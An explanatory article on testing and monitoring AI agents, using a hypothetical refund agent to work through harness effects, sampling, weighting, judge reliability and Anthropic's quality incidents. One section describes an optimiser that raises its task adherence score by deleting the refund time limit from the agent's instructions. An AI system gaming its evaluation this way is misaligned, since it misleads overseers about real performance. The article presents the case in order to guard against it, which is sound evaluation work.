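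A low score can come from the agent, from the software around it (the harness) or from the test. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% entirely because of changes to the harness and the test. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the benchmark's team reports that replacing its standard harness with Claude Code raised the score to 78%, about two-thirds of the total gain, and that correcting the grading raised it to 95%.

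Some of the grading faults came from the range of answers the team accepted. To allow for small variations, the team had run each task three times by hand and calculated the range from the three results. For some tasks all three results were identical, so the range had no width and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Other tasks had more than one valid interpretation. The team regraded eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth because the data it needed was no longer online.

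Nobody had noticed these faults when the best agents scored about 20%, because few runs got far enough to expose them. The shop should therefore expect to find new faults in its tests whenever it adopts a stronger model. It should also check some of the passes. If it corrects only the unfair failures, the score can only rise, even if the graders wrongly passed just as many runs.

Leaderboard scores are a poor guide to how a model will perform in the shop's own software, because the harness can change scores a lot. Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score, but the older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower with it than with the standard harness. The shop therefore has to compare models itself, using its own instructions and tools.

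### From a live failure to the next release

Suppose the refund agent calls submit_refund for the kettle and the call times out. The payment has gone through, but the agent calls submit_refund again, and the customer receives $90. Microsoft's *Improve production agents with closed-loop evaluations in Microsoft Foundry* describes how a team can turn this kind of failure into a test, with a refund agent much like the shop's as its example.

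The team first has to decide whether the agent needs changing. Repeated timeouts may mean the payment service needs repair. A lower score may come from a different mix of requests or a change to the grader.

If the agent is at fault, the team samples traces of the problem from live traffic. Microsoft's software filters out near-duplicates and removes private details by default. A person then reviews each trace and writes down what should have happened, which in this case is one completed refund of $45. The team keeps the agent's recorded reply only as history, because a test that used it as the expected answer would reward paying the refund twice.

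Next, the team recreates the situation in a sandbox, with a simulated payment tool that pays $45 and then times out. The agent starts again from the customer's message and makes new tool calls. Playing back the old tool results would not be enough, because a better version should call get_refund_status after the timeout, and the recording has no result for a call the original agent never made. The shop should also add the opposite case, in which the payment failed and the agent should try again, because otherwise it could end up with an agent that never retries.

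Microsoft advises dividing the reviewed cases into three sets. The team uses a training set to devise a fix, a validation set to choose among possible fixes, and a held-out regression suite to decide whether to release the chosen fix. All the requests from one incident belong in the same set. If five customers received double refunds in one incident and their cases were spread across all three sets, a fix that worked only for that incident would look like a general improvement.

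An engineer can write the fix, or an optimiser can propose one. Microsoft's Agent Optimizer tests changes to the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and model. According to Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry*, a separate model reads the traces of failed runs, diagnoses the cause and suggests edits. Microsoft found that using a better model for diagnosis improved results more than any other single change, including using a better model for the agent itself, but it gives no figures. For the double refund, a likely edit is to add a line to the description of submit_refund telling the agent to check the status before trying again.

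The current version and the candidate then both run on the held-out suite. Microsoft's gate requires a minimum level of quality, a worthwhile improvement in quality or cost, and no decline elsewhere beyond an agreed limit. Some failures block the release whatever the average score, such as repeating a refund or stating a refund's status without checking it. Missing results also block the release, because a test that crashed might otherwise have failed.

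Finally, an engineer reads the proposed changes and approves or rejects them. Microsoft says it has seen fixes that passed the tests but caused new errors on requests the tests didn't cover. In its example, a new rule stops a travel-approval agent from approving a $4,800 business trip without permission, but the agent then starts escalating emergency travel that it used to handle correctly. An engineer reading the new instructions could spot a missing rule, but would find it much harder to predict a side effect like this. Microsoft therefore also recommends trying the approved version on a small share of live conversations, such as 5% and then 25%, before it replaces the old one.

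### Why an optimiser needs rules it cannot edit

If an optimiser can rewrite the agent's instructions, it can raise the task adherence score by relaxing them.

Suppose the shop tests its agent on 100 refund requests, 10 of which arrive after the 30-day limit. The current agent wrongly pays three of the late ones and makes no other mistakes, so its adherence score is 97%. One candidate's instructions leave out the limit, so the agent pays all ten late requests. The judge finds no breach of the new instructions and gives it 100%. The optimiser ranks this candidate first, even though wrong refunds have risen from three to ten.

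This can happen without any intention to cheat, because a search that keeps whichever version scores highest will tend to keep edits that make the test easier. Microsoft therefore advises teams to grade every candidate against fixed business requirements, stored where the optimiser can't change them. Its sample configuration combines the task adherence judge with a code check that compares the agent's tool calls and claims with the payment ledger. For the shop, the fixed requirements would include the 30-day limit, the identity check and the $100 approval rule. The expected outcomes and the graders' prompts need the same protection.

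Even with fixed rules, choosing the candidate with the highest score tends to overstate its success rate. If four candidates each have a true success rate of 80%, and their results vary independently on 50 validation tasks, the highest of the four scores will average about 86% through luck alone. The held-out suite gives a fairer estimate because it wasn't used to choose the candidate.

That protection weakens with use. If the shop tests 20 candidates on the held-out suite and releases the one that does best, it has used the suite as another validation set. Microsoft recommends regularly adding newly reviewed traces. CORE-Bench prepared for the same problem by keeping a second set of papers private until agents scored above 80% on the first.

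An optimiser is also limited by what the graders measure. If none of the shop's graders checks whether the agent explains a refusal, a candidate that refuses late claims in three words will score as high as one that explains the 30-day limit.

### Gulf Air

Microsoft's most detailed recent example of this kind of testing is Gulf Air, Bahrain's national airline. On November 9, 2026, the airline launched a voice agent and a chat agent in Falcon Eye, an application its managers use to analyse operations. The agents look up operational data, do calculations and help build reports. An agent can give a fluent but wrong answer if it uses the wrong database field or misinterprets an aviation-specific rule.

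According to Ahmed AbdulJalil Ebrahim of Gulf Air, the team generated about 10,000 candidate questions from different parts of the business and usually ran selected ones in batches of 100. It sorted the results into successes, failures, errors and cases with no answer, then read the traces, changed the instructions or the code, and tested again. Just before the launch, it ran another 400 questions and made further fixes. At a success rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for 100 questions and 4 for 400, so the larger run would have given a more precise estimate.

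The team had thousands of questions to draw on, but colleagues who approached the agents differently still found problems that the original test design had missed. The team used their findings in the next round. Ebrahim credits the process with fixing "business logic the agent had not understood".

Microsoft tells this story to promote the tools that Gulf Air used, and it gives no pass rates from before or after the changes. The main benefit it reports is that the airline felt more confident in its agents. The case is a useful description of how a company can organise the work, but weak evidence that the method produces better agents. The account also dates from the launch, before the agents had any record with the managers who would use them.

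## How is an agent scored while people are using it?

Once the refund agent is live, its software records each run, a rule selects some runs for graders to score, and the results go to a dashboard that can send alerts. Each stage can lose or distort information, so the agent may get a low score for reasons unrelated to its performance, or a high score despite a serious fault.

### From a conversation to a score

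The record usually follows OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. It divides the work into spans, one for each step, such as a model call or a tool call. Each span includes the step's start and end times and details such as the tool's parameters. For the broken kettle, one span would show a call to submit_refund with an amount of 45, and a later one would show get_refund_status confirming the payment. Microsoft bases its agent monitoring on OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, so it can also monitor agents that run on other companies' platforms.

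In these products, a trace often covers only one turn of a conversation, and a shared ID links the turns. Microsoft can score each trace separately or combine the linked traces to score the whole conversation.

A trace may also lack the messages a judge needs. The tracing that Microsoft added for voice agents in October leaves out message content by default, according to the release notes for *azure-ai-projects 2.11.0* (2026). This protects customers' privacy, but without the words a judge can't tell whether the agent understood "sort out".

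Microsoft's *Monitor agents with the Agent Monitoring Dashboard* explains how continuous evaluation works in Foundry. A developer first chooses the graders, then writes an evaluation rule with a trigger, a filter and a limit. For the refund agent, the process would go like this:

1. The agent finishes a reply to the customer, which triggers the rule.
2. The rule checks that the reply came from the right agent and that the number of evaluation runs in the current hour is below max_hourly_runs. The default is 100, and the software skips any runs beyond it.
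3. The graders score the reply.
4. The scores appear on the dashboard, alongside token usage, response times and the share of runs that finished successfully.
5. If a score falls below a level that the shop has set, the software sends an alert.

The choice of graders matters more than the rest of the set-up. The sample rule in the documentation runs only a detector for violent content. A shop that copied it unchanged would see excellent scores on its dashboard without learning whether its agent was refunding the right people. Microsoft's *Monitor and analyze AI Agent usage and performance* lists intent resolution, tool call accuracy and task adherence among the metrics available for continuous evaluation.

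The trigger can also miss failures, because the rule may never run if the agent crashes before it finishes a reply. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs crash before they are scored, and 855 of the other 900 pass. The evaluation chart would show 95%, although only 85.5% of all runs succeeded. The shop therefore has to read the chart together with the share of runs that finished.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets developers score a percentage of sessions (whole conversations) or of individual traces. Developers can also apply up to five filters based on a trace's properties. AWS uses a timeout to decide when a session is over and ready to score. If the shop set the timeout to 30 minutes and a customer took an hour to choose between a refund and a new kettle, the judge would score an unfinished conversation and probably mark the task as incomplete. A one-day timeout would avoid this but delay every score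 by a day.

Scoring by reply and scoring by conversation also produce different samples. If the shop scores 5% of replies, a conversation with ten replies has a 40% chance of contributing at least one, compared with 10% for a conversation with two. Long conversations, which are often the troubled ones, would therefore be over-represented, yet the judge would seldom score more than one reply from any of them. Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent's quality can decline during a conversation, which is a good reason to score at least some conversations as a whole.

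### More teams record than score

The best available figures on how many teams do this come from LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey from late 2025. LangChain used "observability" to mean recording and inspecting what an agent does.

| Practice | All respondents | Those with agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Some form of observability | 89% | 94% |
| Detailed traces of individual steps | 62% | 71.5% |
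| Release tests on prepared tasks | 52.4% | not given |
| Continuous evaluation | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation at all | 29.5% | 22.8% |

Some respondents in the middle column had no live agent to score, so that column understates how common continuous evaluation is among teams that could use it. Even in the right-hand column, fewer than half of respondents reported it.

These figures are a rough guide at best. LangChain, which sells software for monitoring and evaluating agents, collected the 1,340 responses through a public survey over two weeks, so people interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer. Most respondents (63%) worked in technology, and 49% worked at organisations with fewer than 100 people. A team that scored one conversation in a thousand could have given the same answer as a team that scored them all.

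### What a sample misses

Suppose the refund agent handles 2,000 conversations a day and one in 500, or about four a day, goes badly wrong, for example because the agent pays a refund to someone who isn't the customer. If the shop scores 100 randomly chosen conversations each day, the chance that a day's sample contains none of the bad ones is (499/500)^100, or about 82%.

The chance rises to 75% over a week. It takes about 1,500 sampled conversations, or 15 days, to reach 95%, and by then the agent has failed about 60 customers. These figures assume that the judge flags every bad conversation in the sample. If it flags only four in five, the daily chance falls to 15%.

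The average score won't help either. If the failure became twice as common, the overall pass rate would fall by 0.2 percentage points, far too little to notice in 100 conversations.

The simplest remedy is to check every trace, rather than a sample, for anything code can detect. A program can find a refund without a successful identity check, or two payments on the same item, at almost no cost. The shop then needs a sample only for questions that require a judge, such as whether the agent explained a refusal properly.

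For those questions, the shop can use stratified sampling, scoring a larger share of the conversations where mistakes would cost more. Suppose 40 of the day's 2,000 conversations involve refunds above $100, and the shop scores all 40 along with 60 of the other 1,960. If 36 of the 40 large-refund conversations pass and 57 of the 60 others do, the raw pass rate is 93%. But large-refund conversations make up 40% of the sample and only 2% of the traffic. Weighting each group's pass rate by its actual size gives (40 × 90% + 1,960 × 95%) / 2,000, or 94.9%.

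The shop should put conversations that customers complained about in a separate group and score all of them, because they are few and more likely to contain a failure. It must not include them in the average without weighting, or the agent's score will fall whenever customers become more willing to complain.

### How an hourly cap distorts the average

An hourly limit on runs can bias the average score even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose the agent sends 2,000 replies in a busy hour, of which 80% are good, and 50 replies in a quiet hour, of which 95% are good. With a limit of 100 runs per hour, the judge scores one in 20 replies from the busy hour and every reply from the quiet one.

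| | Replies | True pass rate | Replies scored | Expected passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy hour | 2,000 | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| Quiet hour | 50 | 95% | 50 | 47.5 |
| Both | 2,050 | 80.4% | 150 | 127.5 |

Dividing 127.5 by 150 gives a pass rate of 85%, but the true rate is 80.4%. Averaging the two hourly rates gives 87.5%, which is further off. The error is likely to make the agent look better than it is, because tools tend to slow down or fail when traffic is heavy, and the cap under-represents those hours.

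The shop can correct the estimate by weighting each scored reply by the number of replies it represents, which is 20 in the busy hour and 1 in the quiet hour. The weighted estimate is (80 × 20 + 47.5) / 2,050, or 80.4%. To calculate the weights, the shop has to count all its replies, including the ones the rule skipped.

Weighting works only if the 100 scored replies are typical of their hour. If the rule scores every reply as it arrives, it will reach the cap in the first three minutes of the busy hour. A payment outage from 15 to 45 minutes past the hour would then not affect the scores. The shop should also set Foundry's sample rate low enough that the cap rarely applies. At 4%, the rule would score about 80 replies spread across the busy hour. It would score only about two from the quiet hour, which is acceptable because that hour contributes so little to the day's total.

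### Cost and delay

Teams score only a sample of conversations mainly because using a model as a judge costs money. Microsoft bills for some of its evaluations by usage, and each score requires a model to read the rubric and the conversation. A user on Microsoft's Q&A site reported that one fluency score used 2,452 input tokens and 319 output tokens.

At illustrative prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, that score would cost about 0.4 cents. Scoring three such metrics on all 2,000 daily conversations would cost about $24 a day, compared with $1.20 for a sample of 100. A shop that occasionally pays a $45 refund twice might well consider $24 good value. Task adherence costs more to score than fluency because the judge has to read the agent's instructions and every tool result. If that took ten times as many tokens, scoring three metrics of this kind on every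 conversation would cost about $240 a day.

A spending limit can bias the sample in the same way as an hourly cap. LangChain's *OnlineEvaluatorRunRule*, a reference page for its monitoring product, lists fields for a spending limit and the amount spent so far. If scoring stops at the limit, the sample will leave out the conversations at the end of a busy period. The judge can also receive more requests than it can handle. The user on Microsoft's site found that this had left evaluation runs with the status "Partial", and asked whether the software could retry the failed rows automatically. Until someone retries them, the team should treat those rows as unknown and check whether they cluster in particular hours.

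A cheaper way to cover every conversation is to train a small model as the judge. It would probably make more mistakes than a large one, but when failures are rare, checking every conversation can make up for that. Suppose a small judge catches 60% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 3% of good ones. If four of a day's 2,000 conversations are bad and the judge's misses are independent, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one. A perfect judge that reads a sample of 100 has an 18% chance. The small judge would also flag about 60 good conversations, so the shop could have a larger model read all 62 or so flagged conversations.

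This works less well if all four conversations go wrong in the same way, because a small judge that misses one may miss them all. The shop would also still need a random sample to estimate the overall pass rate, since the judge picked the flagged conversations for looking bad.

The delay in scoring is harder to remove than the cost. Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* describes a system that scores live traces asynchronously, so customers don't have to wait for the judge, but the agent has already paid a refund by the time the score arrives. Microsoft's November 2026 release added rules that score traces on a schedule, and with a daily schedule a fault could continue for most of a day before anyone saw a score. Continuous evaluation can show that the agent is paying $140 refunds without approval, but to stop the first one, the shop has to make the payment system block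 it.

### Why did the score fall?

A score based on 100 conversations will vary even if nothing has changed. Suppose the agent's true pass rate is 90% and the shop sets an alert for any day below 85%. Chance alone will set off the alert on about 4% of days. If the true rate drops to 80%, there is an 87% chance of an alert on the first day. If it drops to 85%, the chance is only about 43%. Waiting for two low days in a row would cut false alarms to less than one a year, but delay the response by at least a day.

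A fall in scores that is too large or lasts too long to be luck has four common explanations: the agent has got worse, one of its tools is failing, customers are asking for different things, or the grader has changed. The team can tell these apart with two controls. It can re-run the fixed release test on a schedule with the same graders, and it can have the current judge rescore a set of old conversations and compare the results with the original scores.

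| Cause of the lower live score | Fixed release test | Old conversations, scored again | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent got worse | Usually falls | No change | The fall begins with a new release or model update |
| The payment service is failing | No change, if the test uses a simulated tool | No change | submit_refund times out more often |
| More customers ask for late refunds | No change | No change | The pass rate for each kind of request is steady |
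| The judge became stricter | Falls | Falls | The fall begins with a new judge model or rubric |

Rescoring the old conversations is the quickest control, because the agent doesn't have to run. If their scores have fallen too, the team can deal with the judge before looking any further for a fault in the agent.

Tool failures usually show up in the operational figures. Microsoft recommends investigating when fewer than 95% of runs finish successfully, and says response times above ten seconds may indicate an overloaded model, complex tool calls or network problems. skohlmeier recommends keeping these measurements in the same system as the quality scores so a team can compare their timing. Foundry also links each score to its trace. If an engineer opens five failed traces and all five show timeouts, the timeouts are probably the cause.

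A change in the mix of requests can lower an agent's score even if the agent handles each kind of request as well as before. With the earlier pass rates of 95% for ordinary requests and 60% for late ones, the refund agent scores 91.5% in December, when one request in ten is late. In January, when people return unwanted presents, the share of late requests might rise to three in ten, and the score would fall to 84.5%, below the alert level. If the shop calculates a separate pass rate for each kind of request and combines them in December's proportions, the score returns to 91.5%. The shop therefore has no reason to undo last week's release, but it may want to improve how the agent handles late requests, because customers are getting worse service on average.

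For agents that look up documents, skohlmeier suggests scoring the search separately from the answer. Suppose the refund agent starts telling customers they have 60 days to return a kettle. If the search returned an old copy of the returns policy, someone needs to replace the document. If the search returned the right policy and the agent didn't follow it, the problem is in the model or its instructions.

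The controls' results may not match the table when a fault occurs only in live conditions. With Claude Code's idle-session bug, for example, a fixed test would probably have shown no change, and the team might have wrongly concluded that users were making harder requests. Several causes can also overlap, as they did in both of Anthropic's best-documented declines.

### When users notice first

Three separate technical failures made Claude's answers worse for some users in August and early September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

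One of these bugs lasted almost a month, from August 5 to September 4, and its effect grew from August 29, according to the company's status notice (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic status*, 2025). According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), misrouting affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

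Anthropic was checking quality during this time. It ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, engineers did spot checks, and new versions went to small groups before everyone else. In the postmortem, Anthropic admits that its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, and gives several reasons:

- Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so a task could still end in a pass.
- The evaluations were noisy, and the company relied on them too much.
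- Each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation.
- Privacy rules limited when engineers could read users' conversations, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback.
- The company had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When negative reports jumped on August 29, it did not immediately make the link.

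The bug was also hard to detect early on, when it affected only 0.8% of requests. Even if every misrouted request failed and would otherwise have passed, the pass rate would have fallen by only 0.8 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 89.2% with a standard statistical test, a team would need about 23,000 scored conversations from before the change and as many from after it. But if failures are independent, a person who sends 50 requests has a one in three chance of encountering at least one failure, and someone who uses the tool all day will probably encounter several.

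InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the difficulty of running Claude on three hardware platforms. Separate scores for each platform would have made the bugs easier to find. A fault that ruins a tenth of the answers on one small platform barely affects the overall average, but it clearly lowers that platform's score. Scoring platforms separately is possible only if the trace records which platform handled each request.

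Seven months later, users again noticed a decline before Anthropic could explain it. The three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026 affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. A week before Anthropic published its explanation, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that a senior director at the chip company AMD had written a widely shared post saying Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Nolan's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (2026) reports that Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

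The idle-session bug took more than a week to track down, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's staff. The bug made the system repeatedly process text that it would normally have stored, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reported reaching their usage limits too quickly. A jump in token usage without a jump in traffic can therefore be an early sign of a quality problem, even though token usage doesn't measure quality.

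Both cases show that evaluation can miss a decline that many users find obvious. In 2026, Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples had made the fixes possible. A company that ignored complaints because its dashboard showed no problem would have been slower to find either decline. Neither case is good evidence against scoring live conversations, because most of the checks that failed were benchmarks, code tests and internal use, and in 2025 privacy rules kept engineers from seeing many of the conversations that would have helped.

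Anthropic's promised remedies included broader tests for every change to Claude Code's instructions and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable. A gradual rollout also makes scores much easier to interpret. If the shop gives a random 5% of customers the new version of its agent, both versions get the same mix of requests, use the same payment service and are scored by the same judge on the same day, so any difference between their scores has to come from the new version or from chance. With 2,000 conversations a day, the new version would handle only 100. If the shop scored all of those and as many from the old version, it would need about a week to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the score from 90% to 85%.

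## How reliable are language models as graders?

An LLM judge can match human reviewers on narrow questions with clear evidence, such as whether an agent looked up the right order. It is less reliable when it has to interpret what a customer wanted or apply a rule across a long conversation. The judge's mistakes also distort the agent's score. If a judge wrongly fails one good conversation in ten, a refund agent that made no mistakes would score about 90%.

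### Microsoft's study of its own judges

In January 2026, kaiqi published a study of four of Microsoft's LLM judges, which score intent resolution, tool call accuracy, task adherence and relevance. Microsoft generated 600 conversations, with 3,378 turns, in which simulated users asked about places, distances and the weather. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini and could call ten mapping functions. Microsoft varied their instructions to make some excellent, some average and some bad. Some simulated users wrote clearly, while others left out details, as in "Is it going to rain there tomorrow?"

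Five models from the GPT-4 family each served as the judge, and seven human experts applied the same rubrics. To test consistency, Microsoft ran the intent judge 100 times with each model on the same input, at a temperature of zero.

| Judge model | Runs that scored 3 | Runs that scored 4 | Runs that scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 | 34 | 62 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 48 | 52 | 0 |
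| GPT-4o | 14 | 69 | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 90 | 10 |

According to kaiqi, scores can vary like this when a model finds two of them almost equally likely.

How much this variation matters depends on the pass mark. At Microsoft's default of 3, all 500 runs pass, so a team that looked only at pass or fail results would never notice it. At a pass mark of 4, GPT-4.1 passes the input 60 times in 100 and GPT-4o-mini passes it every time. At 5, which counts only fully resolved requests as passes, GPT-4.1-mini passes it 62 times and GPT-4.1 never does. This input was probably harder to score than most, though. The scores in the table have an average variance of about 0.24, compared with 0.091 for the less consistent of the two intent judges in the study.

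The experts agreed with each other on 60% to 70% of scores on the five-point scale and on 89% to 93% of pass-or-fail verdicts. A judge that agrees with experts at those rates is doing about as well as another expert would. The leading models reached comparable levels on tool call accuracy and relevance but not on intent resolution, partly because they struggled to decide between partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring, which had also divided the experts. Checking whether an agent asked for the distance between the right two cities is easier than deciding whether half an answer resolved the user's request.

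The size of the gap on intent resolution is unclear because kaiqi labels the same two figures differently in the text and in a table. In the text, kaiqi reports "mean LLM agreement" of 58.7% on the five-point scale and 75.6% on pass or fail, and describes both as lower than the agreement between experts. A table later in the post lists these figures as agreement between the judge models, and lists the judge's agreement with experts as 66.0% on pass or fail. If the table is right, the judge agreed with the experts less often on pass or fail than the text suggests.

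### A better judge or a stricter one?

The study also compared two versions of the intent judge.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts, pass or fail | 66.0% | 75.7% |
| Precision | 61.6% | 90.5% |
| Recall | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| Agreement between judge models, pass or fail | 75.6% | 88.9% |
| Agreement between judge models, five points | 58.7% | 69.9% |
| Variance between repeated runs | 0.091 | 0.061 |

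Version 2 is better on most measures, but its recall fell by 21 points. Recall is the share of good conversations that the judge passes if a pass counts as positive, or the share of bad conversations that it catches if a fail does. kaiqi doesn't specify which verdict is positive, and Microsoft has no obvious convention. Microsoft's *Who evaluates the evaluators?*, about the graders in its agent-building product Copilot Studio, treats flagging a bad response as the positive result, but many people would count a pass as positive.

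The published figures aren't enough to answer the question, but they can be used to estimate the rate that the post omits. Together, the agreement, precision and recall imply that about half of the cases were positive. In the table below, sensitivity is the share of truly good conversations that a judge passes, and specificity is the share of truly bad ones that it fails.

| | If a pass is positive | If a fail is positive |
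|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 83% → 62% | about 49% → 92% |
| Specificity | about 49% → 92% | 83% → 62% |

A team choosing between the versions needs to know whether "positive" means a pass or a fail. If it means a pass, Version 2 catches nearly all bad conversations but fails more than a third of the good ones. The shop could use it to find conversations worth reading, but the pass rate would be far too low. If it means a fail, Version 2 rarely raises a false alarm but misses more than a third of the bad conversations.

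The estimates are rough because the published figures are probably averages over several judge models. The F1 scores in the post are about a point lower than the precision and recall it reports would imply, which is what averaging would produce.

From this comparison and a similar pattern in the other judges, kaiqi concludes that a judge needs only a small set of human labels if its scores are stable and similar across models. That is plausible but risky, because several models can make the same mistake every time.

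The study also covered only one subject, used synthetic conversations, and tested judges from a single company. It gives no agreement figures for tool call accuracy, task adherence or relevance. GPT-5-mini, which Microsoft now recommends for complex evaluations, is newer than all five judges.

### Why 90% agreement can be unimpressive

Two graders can agree often just because most conversations are good. Suppose an expert and a judge both review 100 of the refund agent's conversations. Each passes 85, and they agree on 90. If each had chosen which 85 to pass at random, they would still have agreed on 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5% of conversations on average.

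Suppose an expert and a language model judge grade the same 100 conversations. Both pass 80, both fail 10, and each fails five that the other passes. They agree on 90% of the conversations, but if the expert is always right, the judge has missed five of the 15 bad ones. Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders exceed chance agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so here kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61.

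In *AgentLTL* (2026), a study of whether agents follow required procedures, a program and an LLM judge each decided whether the answers in 1,917 traces were supported by the agent's tool results. They agreed 77.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.09. The program accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%, so a judge that rejected every answer would have agreed with the program slightly more often, 79.1% of the time. The judge may have applied a stricter standard, since its instructions required support for every factual claim, so the low kappa doesn't prove that it was wrong.

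Kappa also depends on the share of conversations that are bad. The judge in the refund example passes 94% of good conversations and fails 67% of bad ones. If only 2% of conversations were bad, the same judge would agree with the expert about 94% of the time, but kappa would fall to 0.27. Kappas from different sets of conversations may therefore differ only because the sets do. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful to report because a drop in the share of bad conversations doesn't by itself change them.

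### Judges do better with narrow questions

Agreement between the judge and human reviewers tends to be highest in studies where the judge is given exact criteria. Chong and colleagues turned each task into a list of subgoals, such as "Agent should cancel reservation K1NW8N". They had GPT-4.1 judge each subgoal separately several times and took the majority verdict. For an agent built on GPT-5, kappa between the judge and a human reviewer was 0.84 on airline tasks and 0.92 on ToolSandbox, a set of everyday tasks such as sending messages and setting reminders.

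Agreement was lower when GPT-4.1 judged an agent that also ran on GPT-4.1, with a kappa of 0.71 on the airline tasks and 0.60 on ToolSandbox. This could mean that the model was lenient with itself, but each comparison used only 27 to 42 subgoals. With 40 subgoals and the pass rates from the refund example, a kappa of 0.61 has a margin of error of about ±0.36. The researchers also counted subgoals that the human reviewer found too ambiguous to label as agreement, which can only have raised the figures.

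*iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents that must account for a user's preferences, found similar agreement with newer models. On 100 runs, the judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. Each run had only one annotator, so it isn't clear how often two people would have agreed. If a conversation has five criteria and the judge's errors are independent, a judge that is right 95.7% of the time gets all five right in only 80% of conversations.

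The contrast between narrow and broad questions also appears within a single study. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared the verdicts of Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with the majority label from three human annotators on 200 examples of coding agents' behaviour. The models agreed strongly with the annotators on whether an agent had read files, kept its environment intact and avoided exhausting its resources. They were less reliable on whether it had followed its instructions, because this required tracking every action through a long log and working out the combined effect.

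The shop could therefore replace "Did the agent handle this refund properly?" with several smaller questions: did the customer choose a refund, did the agent refund the item the customer meant, and did it explain any refusal? The shop can also use these questions on live traffic, because they don't need a prepared answer for each conversation. Code can handle the identity check and the refund amount.

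### Newer models still make mistakes on hard cases

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that six judges, including GPT-5.4, gave to sequences of tool calls with the scores from a program that checked each sequence against a known correct one. On the hardest requests, when the judges could not see the correct sequence, each judge's agreement with the program was between 77% and 82%, regardless of the judge's size.

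Common remedies did little. Asking a judge to reason step by step changed the result by at most 0.3 percentage points, and changing its temperature by at most 0.25. A structured rubric added 4.8 to 6.5 points for one pairing of judge and agent, but helped less for another and made the results worse on hard requests. Showing the judge the correct sequence reduced GPT-5.4's agreement with the program by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9, perhaps because they relied too heavily on the reference.

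The test may account for some of this ceiling. The researchers made requests harder by making them vaguer, but kept the expected tool calls the same. A vague request such as "sort out the kettle" can justify more than one course of action, and a judge that accepted a reasonable alternative would lose marks. Human reviewers agreed with the program on 92.7% of scores in a sample of hard cases, so the fixed answers probably explain only part of the gap.

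A judge that does well on one kind of task may not be the best choice for another. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 judges on 931 runs by phone agents. On five of the benchmarks, the best judge was right 88.3% to 95.1% of the time. Choosing a judge by its results on the other benchmarks gave accuracy up to 4.5 percentage points lower than using the best available judge. Judges sometimes missed a success because they relied too much on the final screenshot, or because the change wasn't visible on screen.

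A more powerful model isn't always a better judge. In *PAUSE* (2026), a test of personal assistants, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people more often than GPT-5-mini did, especially on hard tasks, which is a reason to test Microsoft's recommended judge before relying on it. But in *iOSWorld* (2026), which had people review 128 runs by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, larger judges had no higher kappa (agreement corrected for chance) than smaller ones. The full version of GPT-5.4 did unusually badly because it rejected too many runs.

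Judges can also flag a real error but explain it wrongly. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) asked experienced data scientists to check the errors that three judge set-ups had flagged in τ-bench retail conversations and data-analysis tasks. When the best judge flagged an error, the error was real about 88% of the time, but the explanation was sound only about 65% of the time. In the refund agent's case, a judge might correctly flag a second call to submit_refund but say the amount was wrong, when the actual mistake was not checking the status first. An engineer who fixed what the judge described would leave the fault in place. The reviewers looked only at runs with flagged errors, so the study doesn't measure how many errors the judges missed. All three set-ups also used open-weight models that are no longer new.

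### Length, position and family

Judges can also be wrong in a consistent direction. jamesasher (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents: Techniques to Reduce Variance and Boost Alignment for LLM Judges*, the follow-up to kaiqi's post, describes three well-documented biases:

- **Length (or verbosity) bias:** the judge prefers longer answers, even if they are no better.
- **Position bias:** when comparing two answers, the judge favours the one in a particular place, such as the first.
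- **Same-family bias:** the judge gives higher scores to text from its own family of models.

Position bias is the easiest to test for. If the shop asks a judge which of two versions of the agent gave the better reply, it can ask again with the order reversed and count how often the verdict changes. This form of the problem doesn't arise when the judge scores one reply at a time.

For length, jamesasher recommends a regression, a statistical method that separates the effects of several factors on a score:

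Score = β₀ + β₁ × Agent + β₂ × Length + error

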